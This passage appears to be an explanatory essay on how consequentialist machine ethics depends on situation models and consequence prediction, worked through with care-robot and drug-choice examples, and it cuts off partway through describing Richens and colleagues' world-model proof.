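# Predicting Consequences and Modelling Situations in Consequentialist Machine Ethics

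## What must a machine do to choose by consequences?

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose actions. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguished it from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. They imagined a runaway driverless train coming to a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. They called the driverless trains of the time "ethically oblivious". They put aside the question of whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent, because they wanted to know how to make machines behave acceptably. A robot that does harm in ignorance may not deserve blame, but that is little comfort to the people it hurts. Allen and colleagues wrote that a system meant to minimise harm has to be aware of the harm its actions might do and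 choose among them accordingly.

Consequentialism, an old family of moral theories also called impact-based or outcome-based theory, fits that demand closely. It holds that the rightness of an action depends only on its outcomes. Its best-known member is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, on which an act is right if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everybody, than anything else the agent could have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that a classic utilitarian who condemns a broken promise does so because of the people it will make unhappy, and gives no extra weight to the promise itself. Philosophers call theories that judge acts on grounds other than outcomes, such as a past promise, deontological.

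The definition is broad because it leaves open which outcomes are good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, even an absurd theory on which acts are right when they increase the number of goats in Texas would count as consequentialist.

A machine has to choose an action before its outcomes occur. Many consequentialists offer their theory as a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) and not as a decision procedure (how to choose an act), but a machine needs a decision procedure. The obvious candidate is to predict what each available action would lead to and choose the one with the best outcome.

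### Gips's four requirements

The computer scientist James Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, broke that procedure into parts. A robot that reasons as a consequentialist, Gips suggested, could have four abilities:

1. to describe how things stand in the world now;
2. to come up with actions it might take;
3. to predict what each of those actions would lead to;
4. to judge how good or desirable the result would be.

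Gips writes "could have", which is weaker than "must have". Still, a robot that followed the procedure literally would seem to need every item on the list.

A situation model is the machine's representation of the present state of the world, including who could be affected and what they believe and intend. Consequence prediction estimates the states of the world that would follow from each available action. The evaluation function assigns a moral value to each predicted outcome. Prediction takes the situation model and one candidate action as input, and evaluation takes the predicted situation, so the evaluation will usually leave out anyone missing from the original model. Prediction also has to determine what an action leaves unchanged, for example that boiling a kettle does not move the furniture. This is called the frame problem, and it is harder to program than it sounds.

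Gips located the ethics of the whole arrangement in the evaluation function and, in the same sentence, acknowledged without elaborating the "extreme difficulty" of writing a program that predicts the effects of actions. This division makes sense because the rest of the machinery would work as well for a robot that maximised the number of goats as for a utilitarian one, so nothing in it is distinctively moral. But it also means that a robot with a flawless moral theory can do the wrong thing, because it applies the theory to predicted consequences, and the predictions may be wrong.

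That difficulty remains decades later. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how a machine might weigh several moral theories against one another, assumes that consequentialist theories fare badly when a machine's resources are limited. According to the paper, the number of possible actions grows explosively, and predicting their effects takes a lot of computation when the facts are uncertain or other agents are present. The predictions can also easily be wrong.

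### Whose good, and how much of it

For the evaluation function Gips gave a general form. The value of a predicted situation is

Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ measures the pleasure, happiness or other good that falls to person i, wᵢ is the weight which that person's good receives, and the sum runs over everybody in the situation. A good deal of what divides moral outlooks then comes down to the weights. An ethical egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else something positive. A utilitarian gives every person the same weight.

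Suppose the owner of a roof terrace can keep it private, hand it over to two neighbours, or share it with them. The numbers below are invented. The altruist gives each neighbour a weight of 1.

| | Owner | Neighbour A | Neighbour B | Egoist's sum | Altruist's sum | Utilitarian's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | 6 | −2 | −2 | **6** | −4 | 2 |
| Hand it over | −5 | 4 | 4 | −5 | **8** | 3 |
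| Share it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **6** |

All three moralists agree about what would happen in each case and how much everyone would enjoy it. They choose three different actions only because they use different weights.

Other weightings are possible. A common complaint against utilitarianism is that it justifies sacrificing a few people to raise the total, and Gips mentions one reply, which is to give extra weight to those who are worse off. Most people also seem to give extra weight to those they know. Few would sacrifice a close relative to save two strangers in a distant country.

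The formula does not specify whose welfare to include in the sum. Gips lists whales, robots and people in terminal comas as doubtful cases. If a robot's own welfare counts for nothing, an altruistic robot that weights all people equally computes the same sum as a utilitarian one, because the two would differ only in how they weight the robot's own welfare.

To get the pᵢ, a robot would also have to predict each person's well-being on a scale that lets it add, or at least compare, different people's well-being. Gips called this a "tremendous problem of measurement", and thought that although consequentialism looks more scientific, deontological theories might offer more hope to someone trying to write the program.

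### Expected value

Gips's list includes predicting the situation that an action would bring about, as if only one were possible. Robots can seldom be so sure, so the usual approach is to calculate the action's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, illustrate the method with a choice between two charities. One is certain to save a single patient. The other has a 1% chance of saving a thousand people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 1 life and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so the method favours the gamble. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian defend this choice, even though an expected value is not a forecast and a donor to the second charity will save no one 99 times in 100. They also make clear that the method does not supply the probabilities and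 values it needs, so its user must get them elsewhere.

For a machine built on Gips's plan, the places they come from are easy to mark. Let h stand for a way the present situation might be, a for an available action, s for a situation that might result, and V(s) for the weighted sum Σ wᵢpᵢ in that resulting situation. Then

EV(a) = Σₕ P(h) × Σₛ P(s | h, a) × V(s)

and the robot picks the action with the highest total. P(h) belongs to the situation model. P(s | h, a), the probability of a result given the present situation and the action, belongs to prediction. V(s) belongs to evaluation.

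The evaluation function must measure how much better one outcome is than another, because a robot can't calculate expected values from a ranking alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, while going without is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. The expected value is therefore 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. If the three values are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but the expected value is now 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

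### A resident and her medicine

Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly resident who should have taken a tablet this evening, but the robot does not know whether she has. It would choose what to do as follows.

The machine starts by describing the situation. Given its evidence, the probability that she has taken the tablet is 0.7.

Next it generates its options: prompt her to take the tablet, do nothing, or call a nurse.

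The machine then predicts the result of each option twice, once assuming she has taken the tablet and once assuming she has not. A prompt leads her to take the missed tablet if she has forgotten it, but a second dose if she has not. Doing nothing leads to a missed dose if she has forgotten and an uneventful evening if she has not. Calling a nurse resolves the situation in either case, but takes some staff time and intrudes on her.

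Finally it evaluates those results and takes the expected values.

| | She has taken it (0.7) | She has not (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt her | second dose, −20 | medicine taken, +10 | 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = **−11** |
| Do nothing | all well, 0 | missed dose, −10 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = **−3** |
| Call a nurse | nurse's visit, −2 | nurse's visit, −2 | 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−2) = **−2** |

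The robot calls the nurse. It does so even though she has most likely taken her tablet, in which case doing nothing would have been the best choice of the three. (The flat −2 gives the nurse no credit for rescuing a missed dose. Adding that credit would only widen the nurse's lead.)

The 0.7 and the 0.3 come from the situation model. They express the robot's uncertainty about whether the tablet is in the box now, not about what will happen later. The robot should prompt her if the probability that she has taken the tablet is below 0.4, leave her alone if it is above 0.8, and call the nurse if it is in between. A slightly better camera could change these probabilities, and therefore the decision, without any change in the robot's moral values.

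The example treats every result as certain once the facts about the tablet are fixed, so each P(s | h, a) is 1 and can be left out of the calculation. Prediction therefore appears to supply only the words in the cells and none of the numbers. Suppose instead that a resident who has already taken her tablet would respond to a needless prompt by taking a second dose only one time in five, and would otherwise ignore it, an outcome with a value of 0. The −20 becomes 0.2 × (−20) = −4, prompting is now worth 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 10 = 0.2, and the robot prompts her. Its decision changes because its prediction of what she would do has changed, although a second dose is still just as bad.

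Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, work through the reverse case, in which the present situation is known and only the consequences are uncertain. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he steals it, there is a 0.6 probability that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5. If Hal waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in the first hour, which already brings the expected value of waiting down to −6.

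The remaining figures in the medicine table, from −20 to +10, come from moral evaluation rather than measurement. Small changes in them can also alter the robot's choice. If the nurse's visit is scored −4 instead of −2, perhaps because the resident hates being checked on, the robot does nothing, even though the outcomes are still ranked in the same order. Kolker and colleagues object to putting all outcomes on one scale because, if an injury is −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death, which few people believe.

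A published relative of the medicine case gives some idea of where such values might come from. In Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, a simulated care robot reminds a resident about her medicine; she acknowledges the reminder, and the robot detects, with good accuracy, that she has not taken it. It can report her to a care worker, log the incident, or remind her again. The trouble there is hardly about the facts. It lies between the resident's well-being and her autonomy, and the designers scored the two separately. The expected loss of well-being grows with the importance of the medicine and the number of doses missed in a row, while reporting her at once counts against autonomy as heavily as disobeying her. (Their robot also consults fixed rules and an experienced carer's judgements, so it is not a pure consequentialist.)

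Finally, the machine needs a list of options, which is easy to overlook because it supplies the table's rows and not its numbers. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) describes a household robot designed to maximise expected utility, using probability theory for its beliefs about the world and utility theory for its preferences among outcomes. When the robot was unsure whether it could safely mop the kitchen floor, it could ask the person whether they would be going in there in the next twenty minutes. The care robot's table has no row for asking a question. If asking the resident had a value of −1 because it annoyed her, and she always remembered correctly, the robot could prompt her only when she needed it. The expected value would be −1 + 0.3 × 10 = 2, higher than that of any option it considered.

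A robot can therefore act badly because of an error in describing the situation, generating possible actions, predicting their consequences or evaluating those consequences, even if it does the other three correctly. The bad action alone does not show which step failed.

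## Does a moral theory about outcomes require the agent to forecast them?

Gips's four requirements make prediction look like a part of consequentialism itself. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, ties the need for prediction to a condition. An agent committed to consequentialism must be able to make predictions insofar as it is committed to carrying out the theory in practice. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

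1. Consequentialism judges an action only by its outcomes.
2. An agent has to choose an action before those outcomes occur.
3. To carry out the theory in practice, an agent has to choose actions because of the outcomes they would have.
4. Outcomes that have not yet occurred can influence a choice only through a prediction of them.
5. So an agent has to predict, insofar as it is to carry out the theory in practice.

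Premises 1 and 2 are close to true by definition. Premises 3 and 4 are more open to interpretation than they seem. A sprinkler in an office ceiling opens when heat bursts a small glass bulb. It predicts nothing, yet a consequentialist would approve of nearly everything it does. One could say that the sprinkler merely does what a moral theory recommends without carrying out the theory, or that the engineers carried it out when they predicted that water in a burning room would do more good than harm. Premise 4 does not specify who has to make the prediction.

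### A standard is not a method

Many consequentialists would object to premise 3, because they offer only a criterion of rightness and leave the decision procedure open. Similarly, one supermarket may be the cheapest for this week's shopping whether or not anybody compares prices, and a shopper who drove to all of them to find out might spend more on petrol than she saved.

Later philosophers usually cite the version of this reply that Bales (1971) gave in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had rejected act utilitarianism because people find it difficult to apply in practice. Bales answered that such arguments fail because the critics do not distinguish sharply enough between an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for making decisions.

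Sidgwick had already argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that universal happiness could be the standard of right conduct without being what people always aim at. Peter Railton, in a 1984 article on alienation, described a "sophisticated" consequentialist who usually acts from affection or habit but would change those habits if they stopped doing good. R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow sound general principles without much reflection. At the critical level, someone with time and information works out which principles to have and what to do when they conflict.

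Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, shows that the standard that makes an act right can be very different from the method an agent uses to choose it. He defines an act as right exactly when nothing else open to the agent would have produced more total well-being, counting well-being wherever and whenever it occurs. Plato's dialogues still affect the well-being of philosophy students, so the exact moral value of things people did more than two thousand years ago is still changing. Plato could hardly have included those students in a calculation. On this definition, breaking a moral rule also never makes an act wrong in itself, although a society may be much better off for having the rule, because rules restrain people and help them coordinate.

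This is a good reply to the objection that consequentialism is false because nobody can calculate the consequences, but it is less help to someone building a robot. A criterion that nobody consults has no effect on what the robot does, so the builder still has to give it a decision procedure. Consequentialism recommends the procedure whose use would have the best outcomes, and choosing that procedure also requires a forecast, about procedures instead of single acts. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist also needs some way of noticing when a habit has stopped doing good. A robot built with fixed habits has no such check unless somebody keeps watching what it does.

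### Jackson's three drugs

If someone has to forecast, the purpose of the forecast depends on which consequences determine whether an act is right. Classic utilitarians held that the act's actual consequences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a separate claim, so a consequentialist can replace actual consequences with foreseeable or likely ones and keep the rest of the theory.

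A case from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, shows why many have dropped it. Jill, a doctor, can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug A will certainly relieve his illness, though not completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill has no way of telling which is which. Suppose that partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100, and John's death −1,000. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

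| | B is the cure (0.5) | C is the cure (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | **80** |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = **−450** |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 100 = **−450** |

If actual consequences make an act right, the right drug is whichever of B and C is the cure. Jill doesn't know which, but she knows it isn't A. So she knows that prescribing A is wrong, yet any sensible doctor would prescribe it. If expected consequences make an act right, prescribing A is right, even though she is certain that one of the other two drugs would work better.

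The case also shows that to choose sensibly, a machine has to consider how bad the bad outcomes are as well as how likely each act is to be the best one. A machine whose designers accept the actual-consequences view might instead pick whichever act is most likely to be right. Drug A has no chance of being the best drug, while B and C each have an even chance, so the machine would prescribe B or C and kill half its patients. With these numbers, Jill would have to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure before it became the better choice. A laboratory test that identified the cure would be worth up to 20 to her, the difference between 80 and 100.

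Someone who keeps actual consequences as the criterion can still recommend expected value as the decision procedure, so Jill prescribes A on either view. But the two views can lead to different judgments of the choice afterwards. Suppose a robot prescribes B and the patient happens to recover. Judged by its actual result, the gamble scores 100, more than the cautious choice, A. A designer who adjusted the robot to match that one case would make it more dangerous.

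The expected-value version defines the right act using probabilities, but that doesn't by itself mean the agent must forecast. On this version, the right act is the one the available evidence favours, so a doctor who prescribed A out of habit, without thinking about probabilities, would also have done the right thing.

Some philosophers turned to expected value because they wanted a theory that people could use. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that expected value is even harder to use. An agent looking for the act with the best actual consequences needs to know her alternatives, what each would lead to until the end of time, and how good that would be. Finding the act with the best expected consequences, a task Feldman calls "double-daunting", requires her to know every possible outcome of every alternative,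 along with the value and probability of each.

Feldman then tries to carry out the calculation for a real doctor. Jill must first list her alternatives. A website that Feldman checked listed at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and Jill could prescribe any of them, in any dose, alone or in combination. She must then list the possible outcomes, each of which Feldman takes to be a complete way the world might go. In one of them, Jill prescribes aspirin, and the patient has an upset stomach but feels so much better in the morning that he becomes affectionate towards his wife, and they conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill is supposed to assign one number to how good that outcome would be and another to how likely it is.

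Part of this objection depends on the limits of human calculation. A computer can easily list 24,000 drugs, and could also list the roughly 288 million pairs. But it would still need values and probabilities, and it is no better placed than Jill to supply them unless somebody has given it good medical data. Feldman allows that Jill might consider only the most salient outcomes, but asks how she would know which those are. Jackson's two-column table does seem good enough, as a defender of expected value could point out, but it is so short because Jackson had already done the forecasting and put the results into the story: one of these drugs cures, one kills, and nothing else about them matters.

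### Mill's almanac

Perhaps somebody can forecast on a robot's behalf before it meets a patient. Mill suggested something similar for people. His critics had complained that nobody has time, before acting, to work out the effects of an action on the general happiness. Mill (1861) replied in "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that one might as well reject Christianity because nobody has time to read both Testaments before doing anything. He wrote that people have had "the whole past duration of the human species" to learn what actions tend to lead to, so a man tempted to steal does not have to investigate afresh whether theft makes people unhappy.

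Mill compared moral rules with the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of predicted positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors take the almanac to sea "ready calculated" instead of doing the astronomy there. Mill called these moral rules secondary principles, based on the first principle of promoting happiness, and thought people could keep improving them as they learned more about the effects of actions.

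Later consequentialists have mostly agreed about the method. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Caspar Oesterheld extends the point to machines in a guest essay for the website Reducing Suffering. Oesterheld writes that computing all the consequences of one's actions would be impractical "even for a superintelligent robot", so any sufficiently intelligent consequentialist agent would set up rules for itself.

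In the medicine example, given the original values and predictions, the care robot's best choice depended only on whether the probability that the resident had already taken her tablet was below 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.8, or above 0.8. A designer could calculate those two thresholds in advance and install them. The robot would then make the same choices as it would using the full calculation, without needing predictions about second doses or values for missed ones.

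This arrangement still relies on forecasts, but the designer makes them instead of the robot. An almanac consists of forecasts, and the two thresholds are forecasts in compressed form. In Hare's terms, the designer does the critical thinking and leaves the robot to act at the intuitive level.

There are good reasons to have the designer do the forecasting and give the robot a rule. The designer can spend months on a forecast that the robot would have to make in seconds, can consult doctors and records of past cases, and can show the rule to other people before anyone relies on it. But the designer has to forecast for a whole class of situations, will never see most of them, and knows less about each one than the robot facing it.

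### What the robot still has to notice

The care robot's thresholds are useless without an estimate of whether the resident has taken the tablet. The designer cannot supply that estimate in advance because it depends on what happened this evening. The robot must also recognise that the woman in the chair is the resident and not her visiting sister. Similarly, an almanac gives a star's predicted position, but a sailor still has to find the star, measure its height above the horizon and know the time.

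How much the robot must predict depends on how the designer words the rule. To follow "Do not enter the bedroom after ten o'clock", the robot needs a clock, a floor plan and some control over its wheels. "Never use a drug that might be fatal when a safe one would do" would give the right answer in Jackson's case, but the robot can apply it only if it knows that B or C might be fatal, which is a prediction about the drugs' effects. The designer could replace the prediction with a list of forbidden drugs, but the list would have to cover every patient, including those for whom the "safe" drug is the dangerous one.

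Rules also go out of date. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 rest on the assumption that a resident who has already taken her tablet will take a second one if the robot prompts her. Suppose she becomes more careful and would now do so only one time in five. If p is the probability that she has taken the tablet, the expected value of prompting her is now

p × (−4) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 14p

while doing nothing is still worth −10 × (1 − p) and the nurse's visit is still worth −2. Prompting is now the best choice whenever p is below about 0.83, and doing nothing is best above that. There is no longer any value of p at which the robot should call the nurse. A robot with the old thresholds will go on calling the nurse whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.8. It has no way of discovering the mistake from its own rule, because the assumption that has become false does not appear in the rule. Only the thresholds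 do.

Residents are also harder to forecast than the stars in a sailor's almanac, because they may change their behaviour when they learn the robot's rules. If the robot sends for the nurse whenever it is unsure, a lonely resident who learns this may start hiding the tablet box so that the nurse comes. Eggleston points out that the existence of a rule can also change how an act affects people. Cremating a revered elder, for example, has different effects in a society that forbids it. A designer therefore has to forecast what would happen once the rule is in force and people know about it.

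Rule utilitarianism includes that kind of forecast in its criterion of rightness. On this theory, an act is right if it would be permitted by a system of rules whose general acceptance would produce at least as much well-being as that of any other system. An agent can look up what to do in the rules, but whoever selects them has to predict and compare the effects of a whole society accepting each system, which is hardly easier than predicting the effects of a single act.

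Some cases fall under no rule that the designer wrote, or under two that conflict. Mill thought that every case of moral obligation involves some secondary principle. That is plausible if the principles are as broad as "do not injure people", but the agent has to work out most of how a broad principle applies. Narrow rules, which a robot can apply easily, are the most likely to leave gaps. When secondary principles conflict, Mill's answer was to go back to the first principle and compare the effects on happiness. A robot that followed this literally would still need to forecast consequences in the hardest cases.

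Exceptions to rules raise the same difficulty. Mill held that even the rule against lying has exceptions, and his examples include withholding bad news from a person who is dangerously ill. The exception applies when concealing the truth would save someone from "great and unmerited evil" and only a denial will conceal it. If the resident had a weak heart and asked the robot whether her brother had died, the robot would have to predict how the news would affect her, and whether it could avoid telling her without lying, to know whether the exception applied.

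A cautious designer might have the robot stop and fetch a person whenever no rule fits. This is often sensible, and it spares the robot much of the forecasting. But the rule still relies on a forecast that stopping will do less harm than whatever else the robot might have tried. That forecast could easily be wrong in a kitchen filling with smoke.

So premise 4 still holds, provided that someone other than the machine may make the prediction. Premise 5 then has to apply to the designer and the machine together. The machine can leave more of the predicting to the designer when the situations it meets more closely resemble the ones the designer had in mind.

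### Do duties avoid the problem?

To avoid the burden of forecasting, a designer might choose a different moral theory. Gips could imagine an automated reasoner built on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Rules like these appear to need no deep calculation of outcomes and to produce behaviour that people can anticipate. Stenseke similarly sorts moral machines into "causal engines" for consequentialism, "rule-followers" for theories of duty, and a further category of machines that learn.

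Gert's second rule is "Don't cause pain", which a robot cannot obey without some idea of which of its movements would hurt someone. Oesterheld's essay on Reducing Suffering gives the example of firing a gun. Nobody thinks it is wrong in itself to lift an arm and bend a forefinger, but it is wrong when the hand holds a loaded gun pointed at a person, because of what the movement causes.

The essay then treats duties as simplified versions of consequentialism, but this does not follow. A defender of duties can agree that an act counts as killing only if somebody dies, and still hold that killing is wrong whatever good comes of it. The robot's designer still faces much the same problem, though, because the robot has to foresee the death before it can classify the movement as a killing.

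An agent needs some foresight even to follow rules about the past. Whether the robot promised to wake the resident at seven is a fact about the past, but to keep the promise it must choose an action that will wake her. To avoid deceiving her, it must anticipate what she will come to believe, since a true statement can mislead. Gips asks what a robot should do if it makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. To realise this, the robot would have to predict the effects of keeping the promise.

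Asimov's First Law of Robotics requires much more prediction. It forbids a robot to injure anyone or to let anyone "come to harm" by failing to act. If the law only prohibited injury, a robot could usually comply by standing still. Because it also covers inaction, the robot must predict what will happen to people if it does nothing, and whether anything it could do would prevent the harm. The law sets no limit on which people count or how far ahead the robot has to look. Although the law is a duty, a robot that followed it would need at least as much foresight as a utilitarian robot.

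The doctrine of double effect, which many defenders of duty-based ethics accept, forbids an agent to intend harm, either as a goal or as a means, but may permit harm that the agent foresees as a side effect. Suppose a robot can give a dying patient a strong painkiller that will also slow her breathing. To apply the doctrine, the robot has to predict both effects and work out how they are connected. If the plan would still relieve her pain without slowing her breathing, the slower breathing is a side effect. If the plan works only by stopping her breathing, the harm is a means, and the doctrine forbids it. Most versions also require the good to be in proportion to the harm, so the robot would have to predict how large each is.

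A robot that is bad at predicting would easily satisfy the doctrine. Because it would neither intend nor foresee harm, it would not violate a prohibition on intended harm, even if it hurt many people.

Uncertainty poses another problem for strict duties. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers theories, including theories of absolute duty, that give some moral reasons infinitely more weight than others. Huemer argues that when one of these weightier reasons only probably applies, the theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, making absurd demands or producing paradoxes.

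A robot carrying a hot drink always has a small chance of scalding somebody. If an absolute duty forbids any action that might scald somebody, the robot can never carry the drink. If the duty forbids only actions that are certain to scald somebody, it will almost never apply. The designer could instead forbid any action with more than a 1% chance of scalding somebody. Two trips with a 0.6% chance each would then be permissible, but a single plan to make both trips would not, because the combined chance is about 1.2%. The robot would also need to estimate probabilities, just as a consequentialist robot would.

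Duties still tend to require a shorter forecast than a consequentialist criterion does, about fewer people, and often only a yes-or-no answer. Once a robot bound by "Don't deceive" predicts that a sentence would mislead the resident, it can reject the sentence without predicting how the deception would affect her family next year or adding up anybody's happiness. A consequentialist criterion has no such stopping point, because any later effect could change the total. Gips's greater hope for duties therefore seems fair.

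That advantage shrinks when the duties permit several actions. Savulescu and Wilkinson (2019), in *Consequentialism and the Law in Medicine*, note that most non-consequentialist theories give consequences some relevance. If prompting the resident and calling the nurse both respect every duty, a robot meant to help her has to compare what each would lead to.

### A consequentialist constitution

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four "constitutions", or sets of instructions for a language model, including one for consequentialism and one for duties. One model criticised and rewrote answers in the light of a constitution, and the researchers then trained another model on the rewritten answers.

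The consequentialist constitution agrees with Bales. Its seventh article describes consequentialism as primarily a criterion of rightness, "not necessarily a deliberative method", and lets agents use rules of thumb, social norms and moral intuitions when these reliably promote better outcomes. Someone still has to find out whether they do, and the article doesn't specify who. The constitution leaves more open about whether actual or expected consequences matter. Its sixth article says that rightness may depend on actual, foreseeable, intended or objectively probable consequences, so a model that consulted it about Jill and her drugs would find support both for calling drug A right and for calling it wrong. The constitution for duties requires foresight because it includes the doctrine of double effect.

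Del Pinal and colleagues started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small model, that had been trained to be helpful and not to refuse harmful requests. A much larger model wrote the revised answers. They then trained the small model on 500 of these, covering a broad range of safety topics, and 500 ordinary helpful answers. Before this training, the model gave harmful responses to 92.1% of 240 test requests. Afterwards, it did so for 7.8% with the consequentialist constitution and 6.3% with the duty-based one. The difference between the two constitutions was not statistically significant.

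The moral views that the models expressed did diverge. These are the percentages of 100 test items for each theory on which the model's answer agreed with that theory:

| | Utilitarian items | Duty-based items |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist constitution | 82% | 13% |
| Constitution for duties | 16% | 63% |

This training data included no such statements. As the model learned to refuse harmful requests for consequentialist reasons, its stated moral outlook also changed.

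One of the sample requests is for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. Both revised answers are refusals. The reason given under the consequentialist constitution is a forecast that the plan would hurt the colleague and damage trust in the team, while the reason given under the constitution for duties is that ruining someone's reputation is wrong whatever the circumstances. The larger model wrote both answers before the small model was trained on answers of this kind, so the small model received its forecasts ready-made, much as Mill's sailors received their almanac. The tests measured how often the small model gave harmful responses and which moral statements it endorsed, but not whether it could predict the effects of an action in an unfamiliar situation.

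The drop from 63% to 13% also cannot show which decision procedure the model had adopted. One of the test statements is that certain duties "must always be upheld, regardless of the consequences". Railton's sophisticated consequentialist would reject that statement as an account of what makes acts right, but might still routinely keep promises without calculating anything.

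## Can a machine reach good outcomes without a model of its world?

Spiders build webs that catch flies, although nobody, including the spiders, predicted that they would. Spiders that built better webs ate more and left more descendants. So the premise that future outcomes can influence a choice only by being predicted needs another qualification. Past outcomes can also shape behaviour, and that behaviour will keep producing similar results as long as the world stays much the same.

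Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on AI alignment, calls a system "pseudoconsequentialist" if it behaves in some ways as if it chose actions for their results, but has no explicit model and makes no explicit forecasts. A rat that has learned a maze repeats the turns that led to food last time, which works only if the maze stays the same. Natural selection has the same weakness. It shaped human genes in an ancestral environment without birth control, and they did not adjust when people started using it.

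### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ordinary form as model-free because the program learns the best action for each state directly from its interactions, without a separate model of the environment. A model-based program also learns how the environment responds to actions and can use this knowledge to plan.

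A model-free version of the care robot from the medicine example would try each of its three options on many evenings and average the scores it received for each. These averages would eventually settle near the expected values in the medicine table, so the robot would again call the nurse, but it would store nothing about second doses or the probability that the resident has taken her tablet. It would still need an evaluation function, but to score what has happened instead of what might happen.

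The moral problem with learning this way is that the robot had to prompt her to learn that prompting is a bad idea, and on about seven in ten of those evenings she took a second dose. The designers could let it practise on a simulated resident instead, but the simulation would itself be a model that somebody had to build.

The averages, like the thresholds a designer installs, go out of date if the resident becomes more careful about second doses. Prompting may then be the best choice, but a robot that has stopped prompting will never learn this. A model-based robot might see her refuse a second tablet from her daughter, revise its estimate of what she would do after a prompt, and recalculate.

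### Brooks's case against representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the best-known argument for doing without models in a 1991 article, *Intelligence without representation*. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises the view as saying that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without learning explicit representations. Brooks was reacting to a tradition in which engineers wrote a description of the world into the machine by hand.

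Brooks built his robots in layers. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and the robot had no central map of its surroundings. Brooks also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings than to get from those animals to human reasoning, and he concluded that moving and sensing were the hard part.

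Using the world as its own model works well for the present state of the world. A robot that keeps looking at the floor does not need to remember where the chairs are, and an old map cannot mislead it. It can also check whether the tablet is still in the box by looking. But it cannot observe the effects of a second dose until the resident has swallowed one, and the same is true of any harmful action, because the robot would have to do the harm in order to observe it.

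Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks's argument also leaves open whether a successful machine might have a model that nobody deliberately built into it.

### What Richens and colleagues proved

Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" has become ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly to mean an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

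They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees exactly which state it is in, has at least two actions and does not randomise. It picks each action based on the goal it has been given and what has happened so far.

The simplest goals are to reach some state at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed sequence, and the depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a long series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

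The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The agent is assumed to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, but nothing is assumed about how it works internally.

The proof extracts probabilities from the agent's choices between paired goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes, and an investigator who can't see the door wants to know that figure. She offers the robot two ways to succeed:

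- ring a bell first, and then have the door open on more than k of ten pushes;
- flash a lamp first, and then have it open on at most k of ten.

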